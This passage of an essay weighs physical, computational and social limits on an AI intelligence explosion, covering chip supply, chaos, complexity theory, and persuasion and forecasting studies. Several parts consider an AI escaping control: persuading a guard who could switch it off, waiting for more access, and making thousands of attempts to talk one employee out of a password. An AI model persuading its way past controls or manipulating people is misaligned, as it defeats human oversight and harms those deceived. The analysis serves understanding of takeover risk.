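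The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and his co-authors guessed that a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, which is 100,000 times their figure for a human lifetime. They counted that gap as five orders of magnitude of possible improvement. They then added another 4 to 12, because people learn from poor data and evolution didn't design the brain with foresight, but nobody can check that judgement yet. The GPT-6 figure may also be too high a starting point, since Kaplan put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations. Starting from 10²⁶ reduces the gap to a hundredfold, and the same method then gives about 10 orders of magnitude in total instead of 13.

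Even if the true headroom were a millionth of the estimates' combined figure for software and present chips, effective compute could still grow about a billionfold. However, nobody knows how much more capable a system with a billion times as much effective compute would be.

### How fast can the supply grow?

The supply of AI computing power is growing quickly by industrial standards. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice as much by January 2028. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses enough power for about a million American homes, takes about two years to build.

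Electricity doesn't seem to be an immediate limit on computing worldwide, though it can be at a particular site. Davidson and his co-authors estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, electricity use grows about 1.8-fold a year and would take around eight years to rise a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30% of the present world supply. After that, AI's electricity use could keep growing at the same rate only if the world's power supply did too.

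Memory is already scarce. In December 2026 the market researcher IDC found that long-term agreements and AI orders absorbed about half of the world's capacity for the two main kinds of memory chip (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More as AI's Memory Hunger Squeezes*). IDC expected the shortage to last until at least late 2028. Other buyers are cutting back. IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the lowest since 2012 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*).

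AI companies can get more memory by outbidding phone makers, but they already take half of the capacity, so this can only double their supply once. If their need for memory grew as fast as AI computing power, that doubling would take about nine months. They can reduce their need by storing numbers in fewer bits and using smaller models, but sustained growth requires new memory plants.

More money can pay for more chip factories, but they take years to build. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's earnings from 2025 alone could pay for three years of investment by TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024.

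A new generation of chip-making equipment takes longer still. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, an idea researchers began working on in the 1980s. The Dutch company ASML delivered the first test machines in 2006, and phones containing chips made this way went on sale in 2019. ASML invested in larger optics for an improved version in 2016 and delivered the first machine at the end of 2023. The customer then had to learn to manufacture with it. Engineers spent much of this time building lenses, light sources and mirrors, finding out why they failed, and rebuilding them. Faster thinking would help more with the design and diagnosis than with the building.

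### "Bounded, therefore harmless"

Some critics argue that limits on computing rule out an intelligence explosion. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* claims that even if computers match the brain's processing power, they won't quickly grow beyond it, because Moore's law is reaching its limits. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky calls the general form of this argument "bounded, therefore harmless". He accepts that no mind could expand faster than light, and that it would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. But he argues that something can be limited and still be dangerous, just as a supernova's heat is finite but would overwhelm a flameproof suit.

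He is right that the existence of a limit proves very little. A limit keeps capability from becoming infinite, but it prevents an explosion only if it is low enough. Take the earlier growth equation with r = 1.5, in which capability starts at 1 and would become infinite after two years. A limit of 10 would stop the process after about 1.4 years, before anything very dramatic had happened. A limit of a million would stop it after 1.998 years, and until shortly before then growth would look almost the same as it would with no limit.

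Jafari and colleagues derive limits on how fast a system can improve from a site's power, cooling, memory and bandwidth, and prove that under some conditions these limits rule out singular growth. Even a correct proof of this kind could offer little reassurance, because physics allows far more computation than current chips achieve. A one-gigawatt site performs at most about 10²² operations a second with current chips, but could perform up to 3 × 10²⁸ at the Landauer minimum. Genewein and colleagues observe that growth in finite systems usually slows well before a final limit, but add that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

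Dettmers argues that the limit is close, and Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer that argument. Only evidence about chips can answer it, and the evidence so far suggests that the limit is farther away than Dettmers claims.

### When the limit is far away

Hardware still matters even though its physical limits are remote. A limit a million times above the present level is still 15 years away if supply grows 2.5-fold a year. A company that wanted a gigawatt data centre today would mostly have to wait until late 2028 for it. If an intelligence explosion began now and lasted a year, it would have to run on the chips that already exist and those factories are already set up to make. Landauer's principle would be irrelevant to it, and its course would depend on how much more performance software improvements could get out of a nearly fixed stock of chips.

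An explosion that took a decade or more could draw on new factories and new kinds of chip, and AI might help build them faster. *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI would first direct human workers, making them about as productive as the best workers are now. That could happen fairly quickly because it needs no new machines, but it would raise output only by a moderate factor before people reached their limits. Further growth would need robots that can build factories and more robots, and ordinary factories would make the first ones.

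Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently intelligent system to bypass most of this. If it could work out which protein would fold into any given shape, he argues, it could build its own molecular machinery and stop depending on the human economy. Bacteria are molecular machines that copy themselves in well under an hour, so physics allows fast construction. But existing laboratories would have to make the first such machines, and any design that failed would require another attempt there.

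## What could a far more intelligent system still not do?

A machine with unlimited chips would still have to turn its thinking into changes in the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus on this step in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the debate should be less about intelligence than about power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. As with intelligence and control in Luuk's scheme, someone can have much of one and little of the other. For example, an official of mediocre intelligence can have the authority to close a factory.

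In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so no system can remove them by redesigning itself. Companies have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations or laws may have to change before it makes much difference. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to modernize it is enormously costly. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, however quickly its abilities improve.

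Yudkowsky also applies his comparison of humans with chimpanzees to power. Chollet complains that believers in an intelligence explosion credit intelligence with "almost supernatural capabilities", and Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI calls this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He adds that a person in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. A far more intelligent system might likewise use methods that people wouldn't recognize as solutions even after hearing them described.

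Both examples show that greater understanding can lead to greater power, but they provide little evidence of how long this takes. An unarmed person locked in a cage with a chimpanzee is in serious danger, and humans needed many thousands of years to accumulate the tools and numbers that now give them such an advantage. The air conditioner also obeys the laws of physics. It uses electricity to move heat outdoors, and engineers invented it by learning one of those laws.

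Few defenders of singularity arguments claim that a superintelligence would be literally omnipotent, though some predictions come close. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several, including one that such systems would "know exactly what words to say to make us do what they want". Yudkowsky accepts that physics would limit any mind, and Genewein and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit: fundamental physics, the pace of real time, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete knowledge, computational complexity and logic. Computers are still far from their physical limits, as the comparison with the Landauer minimum showed, but some of the other limits already affect ordinary work.

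### Chaos and missing information

The weather is the standard example of *chaos*, in which tiny differences grow until they dominate the outcome. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. If a superintelligence measured the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately, the error would need another ten doublings to grow as large, so the forecast would last about 40 days. A millionfold improvement would give 60 days. Forecasting a particular afternoon a year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵² times more accurate than the original ones.

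The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before.

Chaos limits detailed forecasts more than plans. A casino can't predict one spin of a roulette wheel but can predict its yearly profit quite well. A ship's captain doesn't need next month's weather if she gets a new forecast every morning. Sometimes control can replace prediction. Nobody can predict which way a broom standing on its handle will fall, but a person can keep it upright with small, frequent corrections. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, recalls John von Neumann's hope that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Nobody has yet achieved this for the weather, because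 steering a storm requires enough equipment to push it and enough foresight to know what each push will do.

Other facts are unpredictable because someone has hidden them. A typical encryption key is a random string of 128 bits. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find it. Greater intelligence wouldn't help with the guessing, because a random key has no pattern to discover, but it might help find ways to get past the encryption without guessing the key. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency did this by intercepting computers in the post, exploiting software bugs and obtaining keys through the courts, none of which required a breakthrough in mathematics.

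### Problems that get hard too quickly

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a puzzle with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, and a computer can solve one with 60 parts in a day. A computer a million times faster could solve one with only about 80 parts in the same time. As with the weather, multiplying the resources by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the result.

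Many useful problems seem to be like this. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list. The number of possible routes grows very quickly as cities are added, and nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the shortest one quickly for every list. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts expect the answer to be no, but the question was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine.

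Ramez Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against the singularity. He supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern answers that this makes no sense, because the AI could produce an equally intelligent mind with almost no effort by copying itself.

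Gwern then reconstructs the general argument, and he thinks every step of it is weak. The argument is that most tasks that matter are hard in this technical sense, so the most intelligent agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It therefore gains only slightly more from solving them, and its advantage stays small.

Hardness results usually concern *worst-case* problems and exact answers. A method counts as slow if it is slow on the hardest possible input, even if that input never comes up in practice. Planning a route on a real map is easier than the worst case, and a nearly perfect route is usually good enough. Programmers have found the best possible route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the best. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees badly to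 follow.

A small advantage can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2,882 with the 3,358 of a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives the program 94% of the points in a single game. If there are no draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that machines could take over without solving every hard problem efficiently. They would only need imperfect shortcuts that are better than ours.

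These replies defeat the general argument, but they don't make any particular hard problem easy. Approximation doesn't help in cryptography, where a nearly correct key is useless, and designers choose problems they believe are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones.

Even there, problems are often only presumed to be hard. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical quasi-polynomial method might take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps where an exponential one takes 2¹⁰²⁴. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found that the attack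 doesn't break the American standards, but expected it to improve. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system, so greater ability strengthened the case for some presumed limits and weakened it for another.

Genewein and colleagues also mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard family of logic puzzles takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. A refutation wouldn't settle P versus NP, because the puzzles could still take more than polynomial time. But anyone who treats a conjecture about hardness as a permanent barrier to superintelligence is assuming that people would already have found a refutation if one existed.

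The limits from logic are firmer, because mathematicians have proved them. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. A superintelligence couldn't write H either, so it couldn't check every conceivable design for a successor. But it could restrict itself to designs it knew how to check, as engineers did when they wrote formally verified proof checkers for Lean.

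### Games that skill can't win

Some contests leave too little room for skill. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A child who moves first can take one counter and then always leave a multiple of four, and no opponent, however intelligent, can beat her if she does. Rock, paper, scissors is similar if one player chooses by rolling a die, since the other player can't then win more than a third of the rounds on average.

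In other games, the side with the better position wins unless it makes mistakes. The best chess program will lose with a lone king against a competent player who has a king and a queen. It could well draw against a beginner, who may not know how to force checkmate. A superior player's chances therefore depend on how far behind it starts and how often its opponent makes mistakes.

A system that has no money, cannot act physically and can be switched off by a human guard might be in the position of the lone king. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can control AI by limiting what it can do, without first giving it the right goals. But real conflicts rarely have fixed rules. The system might persuade the guard, or wait until someone gave it more access because it was useful. Limits on its power work only while people keep them in place, and people have strong commercial reasons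 not to.

### Experiments that take time

Some knowledge can come only from watching what happens. Genewein and colleagues observe that weather, living things, economies and societies run in real time, and that experiments on them can go faster only if someone can simulate them precisely enough. AI research is a partial exception because its experiments run on computers. Medical research depends almost entirely on experiments that run in real time.

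Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On September 9, 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last large trial before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. More intelligence could improve the trial's design, but the disease damages the lungs slowly, so doctors would still have to wait to see whether the drug slows it.

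Waiting for experiments delays the first result much more than it limits the number of results that eventually arrive. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes six, instant discovery would shorten the process only from ten years to six. But roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so a system that could pick the successful ones in advance might produce ten times as many medicines from the same number of trials, even if each trial took as long as before. It could also run many trials at once, given enough patients and doctors.

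Scientists already seem to be meeting this limit. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The survey came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech and relies on scientists' own impressions. A longer backlog might also be good if the new ideas are better than the old ones. Still, it fits Codreanu and colleagues' conclusion that faster early stages of research move the bottleneck to testing and checking.

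A superintelligence might design a perfect bridge in a second, but the concrete would still need weeks to harden. Some logically consistent arrangements of matter may also be impossible to produce with finite energy.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor also propose another kind of limit, which is that trained people may already be close to the best possible performance on some tasks. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan gives different reasons why people don't do better at different tasks. In chess, which he thinks is unlike most tasks, people can't calculate fast enough. In writing, there may be little room for anyone to improve, and in medical research, nobody has the necessary knowledge yet.

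"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for accurate forecasts, so it would be strange if they had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had missed their point. They think human ability comes mostly from tools and training, without which a prehistoric hunter couldn't have forecast an election either. They claim that a well-trained team with good polls and a few simple programs can extract nearly all the useful information there is. The remaining error is *irreducible*. For example, if an event has a 70% chance given everything anyone could find out, the best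 possible forecast is 70%, and it will look wrong three times in ten.

#### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

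| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual debater or member of the public had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

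The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

This result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because speed gave the machine its advantage in persuasion, somewhat as it does in chess. It counts less against their exact prediction. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use prepared passages, which are the sort of simple tool Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Also, persuading people to change their minds about a policy isn't the same as persuading them to act against their own interest.

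The fourth experiment came closer to that. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. But giving up to £1 to a good cause is a small sacrifice, so the result doesn't show that AI could persuade people to hand over their savings.

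Most of the AI's effect on opinions also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

To persuade people, an AI must also get them to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 American voters used a chatbot built for the study for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an ordinary version. A third used the ordinary version and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

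The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation about 21%. The researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings and later added economic news and suggested questions to create more. Even so, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never saw the policy mentioned.

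Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Even if the whole effect fell on the 60% who saw a mention, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The mentions were brief because the chatbot had to avoid suspicion. Velez and colleagues also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it had time to fade, so the long-run difference is probably smaller than tenfold.

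Together, the experiments show that current AI is better than experts at changing minds by text but gains little influence over people who don't want to talk about the subject. This is reassuring about elections, but less so about attempts that need to persuade only one person, such as an employee with a password. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of success, an AI that approached 5,000 people separately would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, unless a failed attempt raised the alarm first.

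#### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A negative score means that the professionals won:

| Contest | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
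| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference between the professionals and the bots is far too small to count as a human victory. Some professionals did better than the team score suggests, since four of the ten beat every individual bot. But professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

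Other comparisons put AI at about the level of the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically level with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving and answering new questions. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment's business is superforecasting. The Metaculus contest doesn't have this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time.

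De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but he had changed his mind by the time he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. De Neufville now works with a company that makes such agents. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander thinks AI equals or beats the best people at ordinary questions, but leaves open how well it does on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

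Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the bots have matched trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. But the bots have caught up very quickly. If human experts are already near the best possible score, the bots' scores should now level off. Otherwise, the bots should pull ahead over the next few contests. The change between spring and summer is too small to show which is happening.

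Results from ForecastBench hint at a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. For some questions, the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price, which is in effect the crowd's estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. The best AI system and the typical superforecaster came close. A shared ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would a market price that already reflects most of what the forecasters know. A more capable system might still find information that nobody in the market had looked for.

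Even a firm limit on how well a system can forecast would only modestly limit its power. Yudkowsky asks why the fact that no person has managed to "eat the stock market" should mean that an advanced AI couldn't. Part of the answer is that a trader's purchases push prices up, which cuts into the profit more as the sums grow. But Gwern points out that an investor who beats everyone else by only one percentage point a year can still make a fortune. Someone who can influence an event also doesn't need to be unusually good at predicting it.

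### How much power fits inside the limits?

None of these limits prevents a system from doing what people have already done, only faster and in more places at once. People have taken over countries without being able to forecast the next year's weather or find the shortest route through a million cities. If a company run by AI grew by 30% a year while its rivals grew by 5%, after 20 years it would be about 72 times as large relative to them as it was at the start. Some companies run by people have sustained 30% growth for long periods.

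The example assumes the rivals do not otherwise change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will use AI too, which raises the standard any one system has to beat. Governments can break up companies, and customers can refuse to deal with them. These checks may limit a system more than physics or logic does, but they work only if people notice what is happening and can still respond. A system that worked much faster than a legislature could gain a lot before the legislature reacted.

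Particular achievements are even harder to predict from limits of principle. Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of these limits doesn't easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the climate and wildlife of pre-industrial times.

Removing carbon dioxide from the air shows why. Human activity has added roughly a trillion tonnes of it, and the minimum energy needed to separate that much out again is less than the world now uses in a year. The oceans would release more of the gas as the air became cleaner, which might double the amount to remove. Physics therefore permits it, but real machines need many times the minimum energy, and someone would have to build an enormous number of them and store what they collected. We also can't work out from the thermodynamic minimum how cheap the best design could be.

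Restoring extinct species is partly a problem of missing information. A superintelligence might recreate a recently extinct bird from preserved tissue. But if a beetle died out and left no trace of its DNA, no amount of intelligence could recover its exact genes, though a superintelligence might design a new beetle that filled the same role in the forest.

No known law of nature forbids a much longer human life, and bowhead whales can live for about 200 years. An AI might quickly find a treatment for ageing, and tests on cells and short-lived animals could give early evidence that it worked. But if the treatment was supposed to add 50 years to human life, doctors would need decades to confirm that it had, even if the first version was perfect.
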